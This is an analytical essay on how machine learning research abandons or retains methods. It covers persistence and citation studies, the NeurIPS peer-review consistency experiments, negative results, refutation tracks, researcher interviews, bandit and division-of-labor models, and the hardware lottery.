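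For each year in which a researcher published, the team measured how closely the new papers resembled that person's earlier ones. A language model trained on scientific papers turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar papers. Comparing a few new papers with a large body of old ones would make the new ones look misleadingly different, so the program compared them with an equal number of old papers chosen at random, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The resulting persistence scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged about 41.

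The score measures how close a person's work is to their own earlier work, whatever the topic. Someone who worked on neural networks in both 2005 and 2015 would score high, while someone who applied neural networks to an old problem would count as having moved away from their earlier work.

Bao and colleagues then related persistence to two outcomes, the number of papers a researcher published in a year and the average citation rank of those papers, from 0 to 100, among all papers at the same conference that year. In simplified form, their regression is:

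outcome = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × (1 from 2013 on, 0 before) + controls + author effect + year effect

The author effect removes each researcher's own average, and the year effect removes changes that affected everyone. The estimates therefore compare years when a researcher stayed close with years when the same researcher moved away. They also control for the previous year's performance and for the number, standing and familiarity of co-authors. The table shows the differences associated with 10 extra points of persistence.

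| | Before 2013 | From 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation rank | no detectable difference | 1.8 points lower |
| Papers per year | 0.23 more | 0.28 more |

The citation penalty for researchers who stayed close to their old work was near zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew slowly to 2.8 points by 2022. Even then, staying close was not obviously bad for a career. When the team multiplied each researcher's number of papers by their citation rank, the product was still higher for those who stayed closer to their old work.

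Part of the link with productivity may come from how the score works. In a year with one new paper, the program compares one paper with one, and in a year with six it compares six with six. If it pools each group, two groups of six papers by the same person will usually look more alike than two single papers, so years with more papers will tend to get higher scores.

The citation penalty is small compared with the other influences on citations. Persistence alone accounts for 0.4% of the variation in rank that remains after the author and year effects, and the full model accounts for 3.1%. Citations are very noisy, so an average effect this small can still be real, but it is too small to predict how a particular researcher would fare. Bao and colleagues also matched 926 pairs of researchers who had looked alike before 2013. The more persistent group published 0.84 more papers a year, and its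 citation rank was about one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

Many researchers also drop out of the data. The number with a usable record fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. The penalty would be slightly larger if those who left had kept their earlier citation rank, and would vanish if their later work had had no impact. Bao and colleagues reasonably call the second assumption extreme, since the leavers' older papers kept being cited, though less than those of the people who stayed. But someone who moved to a company or began publishing in medical journals may have done well in ways that don't appear in conference papers.

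A harder problem is that citations follow fashion. If ten times as many people work on a topic, ten times as many papers are available to cite each earlier one. To allow for this, the team used a program to sort the papers into 30 topics and ranked each paper only against others on the same topic in the same year. The penalty shrank by about a fifth. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but 30 topics are very few for a field this size. A paper on recognising images with a support vector machine could easily share a topic with a more fashionable one that uses a neural network. Bao and colleagues accept that they cannot separate reviewers' preferences from real differences in quality.

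### Did earlier success slow people down?

Bao and colleagues also argue that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly. If so, the people with the most influence over a field would be the slowest to correct its errors. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence for the citation penalty.

Bao and colleagues find that a high citation rank in one year goes with a slightly lower rank later (a coefficient of −0.08), but this is probably not relevant because the author effects could produce it on their own. These effects measure each year against the researcher's own average, and deviations from an average always add up to zero. Suppose a researcher has four years of data and the rank varies purely by luck. If one year is 15 points above the average, the other three must be 5 points below it on average, so the good year seems to lower the rank in the others. Economists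 call this Nickell bias. Researchers in this regression have about four years of data each, so the bias could easily account for the coefficient. Bao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their estimate of the citation penalty is similar when they leave out the previous year's rank.

A separate regression tests this directly by predicting persistence from earlier performance. One extra paper in the previous year is associated with 3.2 more points of persistence, but 10 extra points of citation rank are associated with only 0.15. The result therefore applies much more to prolific researchers than to influential ones. Part of the association would also arise automatically, because the previous year's papers join the pool of earlier work, and papers from consecutive years often come from the same project.

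This regression also pools all 20 years and compares researchers only with themselves. It can show that people stay closer to their earlier work after a productive year, but not that the field's stars were slower than others to take up deep learning.

### Methods that lost their share

The clearest data on the narrowing of methods are the publication rates from Koch and Peterson, who searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords, then used a statistical model to find when the rate of new papers changed. They write that the rivals of neural networks "effectively faded away after 2013", and a later review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), describes them as fading rapidly around 2014. The rivals' share of the field fell but their output did not, although both descriptions suggest a collapse.

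Different methods took turns being popular from the 1980s through the 2000s. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose reasoning people can inspect, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support vector machines followed in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian nonparametrics in the 2000s. The latter are probability models that can grow more complex with more data, for example by adding new clusters. Given the data and computers of the time, all of these methods were reasonably competitive on accuracy.

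The change seems to have begun at the leading conferences. Bao and colleagues compared NeurIPS and ICML with 579,973 machine learning papers from all kinds of venues. Mentions of six classic topics declined first at the two conferences and later in the wider literature. Over the same years, the topics at both conferences became more like those at ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013.

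Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks. When a paper's importance depends on beating the best score, the safest career choice is to improve the leading method slightly. Benchmarks also reward accuracy and little else. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favour methods that learn from little data. Tables of final scores have largely replaced them, which makes it harder to publish a method that needs a hundredth of the data but scores one point lower.

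Benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because the variety of methods flourished for about 25 years while benchmarks spread through the field. Benchmarks also helped unfashionable methods gain acceptance. Hidden Markov models and neural networks both overcame years of scorn by winning public competitions, and a community that relied on theoretical taste might never have accepted them. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' account of benchmarks describes deep learning as a triumph for benchmarking.

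Koch and Peterson add two other causes. Graphics cards and very large datasets helped neural networks far more than any rival method, so from 2012 they could keep outperforming other methods just by getting bigger. Companies had the money to make them bigger and little reason to try anything else. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. This combined explanation is more convincing than benchmarks alone, but it rests on interviews and the order of events, and there is no second machine learning field without benchmarks to compare.

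None of these data can show whether a method deserved to fade. If ten more years of engineering would have let Bayesian nonparametrics make full use of graphics cards, its publication curve since 2013 would still look just like that of a method with no such potential, because in both cases nobody did the work. One would also expect a level curve from a mature tool that people use without writing papers about it, as data scientists still do with many of the older methods.

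The answer also depends on what a method is meant to achieve. In 2017 NeurIPS gave its award for lasting influence to a 2007 paper by Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht on training support vector machines efficiently. In their speech they recalled how strictly the conference had once insisted on mathematical rigour, and compared deep learning to "alchemy" because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun replied that sticking to methods because they come with a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Later results on accuracy with large datasets have overwhelmingly supported LeCun. But Rahimi and Recht's complaint was about understanding, which citation ranks and publication counts don't measure.

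## Experiments on peer review and interviews with researchers

A method can disappear from conferences because researchers lose interest in it or because reviewers keep rejecting papers about it. Publication counts look the same either way, so telling the two apart requires evidence about the reviewing. NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewers by having two committees judge the same papers.

### The same papers, judged twice

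In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers into two committees, mostly at random but with some adjustment so that both had experts in every area. Each committee judged the papers independently, though four papers dropped out. Lawrence recalls in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) that Cortes had guessed the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, while he had guessed 20%.

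NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with more than five times as many papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 figures, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 figures.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
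| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 39% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The two committees disagreed on a quarter of the papers. Both rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on 35–39% of all the papers, so careful reviewing removed only about a third of that disagreement. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted.

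The field's growth between 2014 and 2021 did not noticeably make reviewing less consistent. Beygelzimer and colleagues also conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, presumably because it would have to choose among good papers that reviewers rank differently.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates the same quantity for ICLR without a new experiment, using the public scores of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. Its statistical model splits the variation in scores into differences between papers and differences between reviewers, then simulates two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagree on 20–25% of papers. This rate shows no clear trend over the period, even though submissions grew 24-fold.

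The true rate is probably a little higher. When Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment, it gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of papers, not counting withdrawn ones. One likely reason is that ICLR reviewers see each other's scores before finalizing their own, and the model wrongly counts the resulting convergence as agreement about quality.

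### Seven years of citations

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the 2014 submissions were later cited. Among accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). They traced 680 of the rejected papers, a little over half, and found a correlation of 0.22. The most cited of these rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

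The contrast is partly a statistical artefact. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores followed a bell curve, NeurIPS accepted exactly the top quarter, and a higher score meant the same gain in citations at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among the accepted ones. With some 400 accepted papers, chance alone would seldom lower 0.15 to 0.05. The reviewers were therefore probably worse at ranking the good papers, but by less than the two correlations suggest. "Good at identifying poor papers" is also an overstatement, because a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

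Another problem with using citations to judge reviewers' choices is that acceptance at a famous conference brings a paper more readers, which makes those choices look better. But researchers often revise a rejected paper before publishing it elsewhere, so a rejected paper that did well may have been worse when the committee saw it.

### Bad luck and shared taste

Bad luck in reviewing mostly delays papers. Machine learning has three leading conferences a year, and a paper with an even chance at each has a 7 in 8 chance of getting into at least one. But if reviewers everywhere dislike the paper's approach and its chance is 5% each time, its chance of getting in after three attempts is only 14%.

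The NeurIPS experiments are strong evidence that many good papers are rejected from a given conference by chance. They don't show whether reviewers systematically reject unfashionable ideas, which is the more serious criticism, because both committees came from the same community and may share its preferences. If NeurIPS had run one in 2005, when Geoffrey Hinton's circle was struggling to publish, two committees that both rejected a good neural network paper would have counted as agreeing.

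Diaz-Rodriguez argues in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that reviewers treat complexity and scale as signs of depth, so simple ideas tested in small experiments struggle to get published. This fits the field's reliance on benchmarks, but the evidence for it is mostly opinion, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Researchers could test it directly by giving reviewers the same result in a fashionable and an unfashionable form and comparing the scores.

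People more often point to famous rejections. In 2014, the year of its first peer-review experiment, NeurIPS rejected the paper by Hinton and two colleagues on distillation, a now routine way of training a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR rejected the original paper on word2vec, an influential way of representing words as lists of numbers, from its main programme in 2013. It also rejected Mamba in 2024 and, as Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note, Distributed Shampoo in 2021. Distributed Shampoo, an optimizer related to Muon, later won a public competition for training algorithms.

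These four cases can't be used to estimate how often reviewers reject good papers, because nobody has counted the equally good papers that were accepted at the first attempt. They also don't show that reviewing destroys ideas, since all four ideas succeeded anyway. Other groups were already building on Mamba when ICLR rejected it, because its inventors had posted the paper online. If a rejection ever led an unknown student to abandon an idea as good as word2vec, nobody would know to include it in a list like this.

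### Failures that nobody publishes

Many ideas disappear before peer review, when a researcher tries one, gets a score below the best existing method and never writes it up. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) call it a negative result when a new method doesn't significantly beat existing ones on a relevant set of problems.

They attribute the lack of published negative results to how reviewers judge papers. Conferences ask for significance and novelty, which are hard to assess, so reviewers fall back on benchmark scores. Researchers who must publish regularly then choose projects that are unlikely to fail. Negative results are easier to publish when they show that an established method does worse than people thought. A well-known example is Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' 1994 analysis of vanishing gradients in recurrent networks.

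When failures go unpublished, research groups repeat each other's work without knowing it. Two groups developed GoogLeNet and VGG, both very deep image networks, independently and at the same time, and the overlap was obvious because both networks succeeded. When several groups try the same bad idea, each has to discover for itself that the idea fails. Researchers in some other sciences reduce this waste by registering studies before running them. A NeurIPS workshop tried to introduce the practice, but it has not caught on in machine learning. Workshops such as "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" publish failures but carry much less prestige than the main conferences, and an online journal for negative results had published little in the years before 2024.

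Karl and colleagues admit that they have had papers rejected for lacking competitive results, and they offer arguments but no counts. Their argument about repeated work is a convincing explanation of why researchers persist with dead ends, since a direction lasts longer when each newcomer has to rediscover its failures.

Publishing failures could lead researchers to abandon more good ideas by mistake, because readers can't easily tell a bad idea from a bad attempt. For example, the simplified recurrent network minGRU did badly on a copying test with one layer but almost perfectly with three. A short note reporting only the one-layer result would have been accurate but would have put people off a method that works. Reports of negative results are therefore most useful when they include how hard the researchers tried and which settings they used, as the better re-evaluations do.

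### A track for refutations

Errors in accepted papers can attract researchers to directions that may not deserve the attention. Journals can print corrections and force retractions, but machine learning conferences generally leave both to the paper's authors. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and a link from each critique to the paper it disputes. NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track.

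Researchers have disputed the results of some celebrated papers. In 2022 ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper that claimed training on a small synthetic summary of a dataset protects the privacy of the people in the dataset. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result being proved. Doc2Vec, a way of representing whole documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

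Critics often have nowhere good to publish. Keller Jordan, the main developer of Muon, found that a 2024 paper had compared its new optimizer with a badly tuned baseline. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the community would not value a paper about it. Even a critique in Distill, a respected online journal, has only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

The examples show that prominent errors happen, but not how often, and they are not a neutral sample. Francesco Orabona, who co-wrote the proposal, had disputed the novelty of another award-winning paper it lists, and Schaeffer had taken part in two of the other disputes.

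One of the three objections Schaeffer and colleagues consider is that the main tracks already accept important critiques. For example, NeurIPS gave an award in 2021 to a paper showing that many reported advances in deep reinforcement learning were not real improvements. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this paper covered work up to six years old, so the field had already lost years, and that reviewers are often indifferent to the work being criticized or have ties to it. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile papers, which they would control with strict standards and a right of reply.

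The third objection is that refutations can be wrong too. The proposal cites critics of a defence against manipulated images who found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. This objection is more serious than the proposal suggests, because a prestigious refutation could lead researchers to abandon a sound direction. The three careful re-tests of optimizers in 2025 reached three different verdicts on Muon, and any one of them could have appeared in the proposed track.

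No major conference appears to have adopted a track by that name as of December 2026. The closest is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018 to invite people to rerun published experiments. In 2026 it became an official track at NeurIPS, the first track at a major machine learning conference dedicated to such work, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 101 papers on the subject, had recommended a broader track that would also cover research on how to choose between methods and what rewards careful work.

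Schaeffer and colleagues had already argued that reproducibility is too narrow a standard, because a reproducible result can still be misleading, as with the neural recommender with weak baselines. A reproducibility track will catch such papers only if its reviewers also welcome new baselines.

### Twenty-six interviews

Interviews can reveal decisions that never resulted in a paper. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues spoke for about an hour each with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. The interviews took place between November 2022 and May 2023, as ChatGPT was changing the field.

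The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After a breakthrough, researchers rush to apply the new method to every task they can find, which one interviewee called "land grab stuff". The work is easy and has low status, but it gets cited. Asked to identify their own papers of this kind, one researcher joked that you could sort their publications by citations and start at the top. Once the obvious applications run out, researchers turn to the method's flaws, which sometimes leads to the next breakthrough.

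The rush is useful because it quickly reveals where a method fails, but several interviewees thought it had gone too far with deep learning. One complained that once everybody converges on one approach, "everything else gets abandoned". In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson makes a similar complaint about "herd mentality", using image generators called GANs as his example.

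One interviewee said that anyone who tries to break with the current paradigm gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Only a minority of interviewees complained of this kind of shared taste among reviewers. Far more worried that the field had grown too large for its supply of experienced reviewers. The number of people publishing at the field's main venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022.

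The researchers interviewed also disagreed sharply about benchmarks. Some blamed benchmarks for cutting off funding for ideas that did not perform well immediately, including neural networks before 2011. Others credited measurement with finally getting the field to drop elegant methods that didn't work. The cases of Cyc and Hinton's programme suggest that both accounts can be true.

Everyone interviewed had published at least three papers, and most worked at Western institutions. Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge that they heard mainly from people who had succeeded and stayed in the field. A researcher who left the field after reviewers kept rejecting their idea would not have qualified. The interviews are good evidence that researchers feel pressure to follow the leading method, but weak evidence about how many good ideas have been lost because of it.

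### What software makes easy

Interviewees said that researchers used to write most of their own code, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time reimplementing other people's papers. Shared libraries then made the popular methods very easy to use, and the time new students needed to get started fell from six months to a few weeks. One interviewee said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery, by analogy with Hooker's hardware lottery.

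The effect depends on how much work one method takes relative to another. Suppose two methods each take six months to set up, and a library then cuts one of them to two weeks. The other still takes six months, which is now about 13 times as long. Reviewers also expect a new system to compete with ones built on the shared tools, so a researcher with an unusual method has to match years of other people's engineering. Several interviewees compared popular software to a research grant that pays only for certain kinds of work.

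Citations reflect this concentration. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Only two other papers had ever reached 20% in a single year: the original transformer paper, with 27%, and an earlier paper on representing words, with 21%. These figures measure attention more than use, because a paper can cite BERT without using it.

Shared software can also spread errors. One interviewee had used popular evaluation code that made an unstated assumption about the data and produced hugely inflated scores. An hour before a deadline, another interviewee found that the students had split the text into words in two incompatible ways. The team published anyway, reasoning that a correction could only improve the results.

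Of the pressures the interviewees described, software is the one best supported by evidence from outside the interviews. It held back both capsule networks and MiniMax's linear attention, though neither case proves that researchers abandoned a good idea because of software. Doctoral students often can't afford to write the software that a promising method needs, while a company such as Moonshot AI can.

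### What researchers think other researchers believe

People may also drop an idea because they expect others to dislike it. In mid-2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people in natural language processing for their views on 32 controversial statements and for their guesses at how the rest of the community would answer. About two thirds agreed that most research in the field was "of dubious scientific value".

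Respondents often guessed wrong about their colleagues' views. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with whatever computing power and data become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought knowledge of linguistic structure was necessary. Gururaja and colleagues found the same pattern in interviews, where many people said others valued scale but few valued it highly themselves as a research contribution.

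A researcher who shares the majority's doubts about scale, but thinks few others do, may choose a project about scale because it looks easier to publish. If enough researchers do this, a field can abandon a direction that most of its members still believe in. The survey makes this plausible but does not show that it happened, because it measured opinions rather than choices of project.

The majority's private opinion was not a good guide to what would work either. Models have improved enormously since 2022, largely through greater scale, and the 17% now look closer to right than their colleagues. Researchers who followed the consensus they imagined may well have chosen better than those who followed the real one.

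## Models of why a field drops good ideas or keeps bad ones

A field can lose a good idea even if its researchers report honestly, review fairly and draw sensible conclusions from their results. Suppose an established method succeeds half the time and a new one would succeed 60% of the time, but nobody knows the second figure. Researchers try the new method ten times and drop it if it succeeds four times or fewer. Bad luck alone would make them drop the better method about 17% of the time.

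If researchers ran 50 trials and dropped the method after 24 or fewer successes, the risk of wrongly dropping it would fall to about 6%. The error tends to last because people who drop a method stop producing the results that would prove them wrong.

The opposite error, keeping a bad method, usually corrects itself. If the new method succeeds only 40% of the time, the ten-trial rule wrongly keeps it in about 37% of cases. But people then go on using it, and the chance of 25 or more successes in 50 trials is only about 10%. A field that judged purely by results would therefore keep bad ideas often but briefly, and abandon good ones less often but for longer. The small design features that image researchers tried and quickly dropped fit this pattern. Cyc doesn't, because it never produced public scores that could count against it, so long persistence like Cyc's needs another explanation.

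Statisticians call repeated choices among options with unknown odds bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing it. The simple version assumes that the odds stay fixed, but in machine learning they often improve as computers get faster. Suppose a method succeeds 30% of the time today and gains two percentage points a year, while an old method stays at 50%. Dropping the first method now is correct, but it will match the old one in ten years and succeed 60% of the time in fifteen, and nobody will know unless they retest it. If researchers retested it every five years with ten trials, the first retest would produce one fewer success on average than using the old method, and the third would detect the improvement 83% of the time. Real retests take far more effort, since someone has to rebuild the software and relearn how to make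 the method work.

### Does sharing results too quickly do harm?

In 2007 and 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of researchers facing a bandit problem, in which they chose between a known method that succeeded 50% of the time and a new one that succeeded 50.1% of the time. In the 2007 version, each researcher thought the new method's success rate was either 50.1% or 49.9%, and started with a random degree of belief that it was the better method. In every round, researchers used the method they favoured 1,000 times, then updated their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts.

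The update multiplies the odds that the new method is better by (0.501/0.499) raised to the power of successes minus failures. A researcher who is 52% confident in the new method and gets 485 successes and 515 failures becomes 49% confident and drops it. Even though the new method is better, about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials contain more failures than successes.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results. The ring was slower but more often settled on the better method. An unlucky batch of results reached only a few people in the ring, so others kept testing the new method long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman calls the benefit transient diversity, meaning that a group should explore several options for a while before agreeing on one.

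Stubbornness had a similar effect in the 2010 simulations. When researchers began with very strong beliefs, full sharing worked better because they no longer gave up after one bad batch of results. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Cycorp, with a determined founder and a closed system, was in roughly that position. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn that whatever keeps a community diverse can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a successful theory.

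*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations across a wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more. At 52.5%, only about 5% of batches of 1,000 trials are misleading, and pooling ten batches gives a misleading result less than once in a million times.

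Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, against 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when the group is small, the batches are small and the methods are nearly equal. Even then, they recommend sharing everything and either having some people keep testing the less popular method or requiring more data before anyone decides. *The Mix Matters*, which uses a newer bandit model, reports a similar result. In its simulations, moving towards colleagues' opinions harmed inquiry only when researchers put immediate payoffs ahead of exploration.

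Some comparisons in machine learning fall in the narrow range where sharing hurts, since many papers have reported small gains from a handful of noisy runs. But a mistake in that range does little harm. A group that wrongly drops Zollman's new method loses one success in every thousand tries. The loss would become serious only if a tiny advantage grew with scale, and none of these simulations includes that possibility.

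The historical evidence for Zollman's effect is also weak. His example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which doctors neglected for decades before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that it was largely right. The usual explanation is that in 1954 a prominent specialist, Eddy Palmer, examined more than 1,000 people, found no bacteria because his method was unsuitable, and persuaded other researchers to stop looking. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. So researchers had largely dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer published.

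*Perceptrons* has a similar history, in that people blamed a famous publication for an abandonment that had mostly happened already. Radomski and colleagues add that a mistaken result that circulates widely reaches more critics as well as more believers. They also say they know of no good replacement for the ulcer case.

### How competition for credit spreads people out

A field may be able to keep several approaches alive without anyone being stubborn or badly informed. In *Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered a field where everyone is rational and sees the same evidence. In his example, all chemists on the morning of 23 April 1787 accept phlogiston, a substance they think burning materials release. At noon an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier shifts the support to 0.49 for phlogiston and 0.51 for the rival theory, and they all change sides. The LessWrong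 essay *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* explains that each chemist is right to believe the better-supported theory, but the community would do better to keep some people working on each.

Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this division. Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem. Approach A has a 70% chance of being the one that works, approach B has a 30% chance, and one researcher is enough to find out whether an approach works. The first to succeed gets all the credit, and everyone on the winning approach is equally likely to be first.

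| People on A | People on B | Expected share of credit on A | Expected share on B | Chance that someone solves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7% each | 30% for the first to move | 70% |
| 8 | 2 | 8.75% each | 15% each | 100% |
| 7 | 3 | 10% each | 10% each | 100% |

When all ten people work on A, any one of them can do better by moving to B, even though B is less likely to work. People keep moving until three are on B, and then nobody gains by switching. If all ten had cared only about working on the approach most likely to succeed, they would have stayed on A and failed 30% of the time.

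Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), uses similar reasoning to explain why science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery adds little for society, so rewarding only the first encourages people to work where they are most likely to add something. He argues that in some situations the rule divides effort especially efficiently.

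The result depends on what researchers know. Kitcher and Strevens assumed that scientists know how their colleagues are divided among the approaches and what each approach's chance of success is. Michael Weisberg, in a project summary also titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened both assumptions and got very different behaviour. In the example above, if all ten researchers start on A but each thinks that five others are already on B, moving seems to offer only a sixth of 30%, or 5%, so all ten stay on A. The survey in which language researchers badly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale suggests that such mistakes are common.

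### One benchmark, shared tools

Competition also stops spreading researchers across approaches when everyone competes for the same short-term prize. Suppose credit goes only to whoever tops this year's benchmark. Approach A still has a 70% chance of doing so, but B, which needs years of work, has only a 3% chance this year. A researcher who moves to B can now expect 3% of the credit, compared with 7% on the crowded A. So everyone stays on A, even though B still has a 30% chance of being right in the long run. Credit-seeking spreads researchers out as Kitcher and Strevens hope only if rewards reflect an approach's eventual value.

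Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, extend this criticism from methods to aims such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They describe a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt goals without good reasons, and they count the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example. That example is too harsh on benchmarks, which have also rescued unpopular methods that worked. The criticism fits better where a benchmark no longer measures anything useful, as with the tiny web-page datasets in graph learning.

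Shared tools can keep a field on an inferior method even without a benchmark. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues for running several projects in parallel on any problem worth pursuing, except that a single project can be better if concentrating effort brings large enough gains. Software creates this kind of gain. Suppose a method's value is its merit plus one point for every ten users, who maintain its tools. The old method has a merit of 10 and 100 users, so its value is 20. The new one has a merit of 12, so all 100 users would get 22 if they switched together. But the first to switch would get barely more than 12, so no individual has a reason to go first.

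A field can keep the worse method, possibly for a long time, even when every researcher has chosen sensibly. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, argue that modern machine learning is in this position. People have built up so much software, skill and intuition for neural networks that switching would take a great deal of work. Fishman and Hancox-Li think researchers can only learn whether an alternative is better by putting a similar amount of work into it. That is probably too strict, since experiments at several small sizes can reveal a trend with less work, but a single small trial is not enough.

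### Lakatos's test

Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a whole research direction, which he called a research programme. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) describes a programme as having core hypotheses, such as Newton's three laws of motion, and auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to observations, such as how to measure mass and how much error to allow. When a prediction fails, scientists usually protect the core by changing an auxiliary hypothesis.

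Lakatos called a research programme progressive if changes made to protect it lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after the event. One of his examples shows how long it can take to tell which kind a programme is. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception, and for decades his supporters blamed impure samples. About a century after Prout's proposal, physicists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37.

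Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and that it can be rational to stay with one. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos replied that people may stay if they admit how badly their programme is doing, but that journals may refuse their papers and funders may reject their applications. If journals and funders had applied that policy strictly in 2000, they could have ended research on neural networks.

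Lakatos's test probably could not have separated neural networks from Cyc in the late 1990s. Defenders of both had an auxiliary hypothesis ready, that neural networks needed more data and faster computers, or that Cyc needed more hand-written knowledge. Dotan and Milli note that blaming a shortage of computing power or data is a typical way to protect a favoured kind of model. They also point out that the comparison with Lakatos is loose, because a kind of model is not a theory and has no hypotheses at its core.

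Lakatos's test is more useful if people state their predictions in advance, with amounts and dates. A prediction that the error rate will fall by a tenth with each doubling of the data can turn out wrong within a year, whereas people can use "neural networks will work when computers are faster" to excuse any failure. Cyc's 1985 plan contained a prediction with amounts and dates, and if Lenat's team had published the figures, outsiders could have applied the test by about 1990.

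### The hardware lottery

None of these models includes the hardware that researchers use, although it decided many of the cases in this history. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, "not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions".

Her earliest example is the analytical engine, a programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precise enough. Electronic parts made such machines practical about a century later, and engineers then had to rediscover several of his ideas, including memory and programs that choose between next steps.

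The main example is neural networks. An ordinary processor handles complicated instructions well, but more or less one at a time, and it often has to wait for data from memory. A neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications, which can all be done at once. Several groups built special chips for this in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a mass market they could not afford to keep improving them. Even in 2020, developing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30–80 million. The video game market eventually funded suitable hardware. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards.

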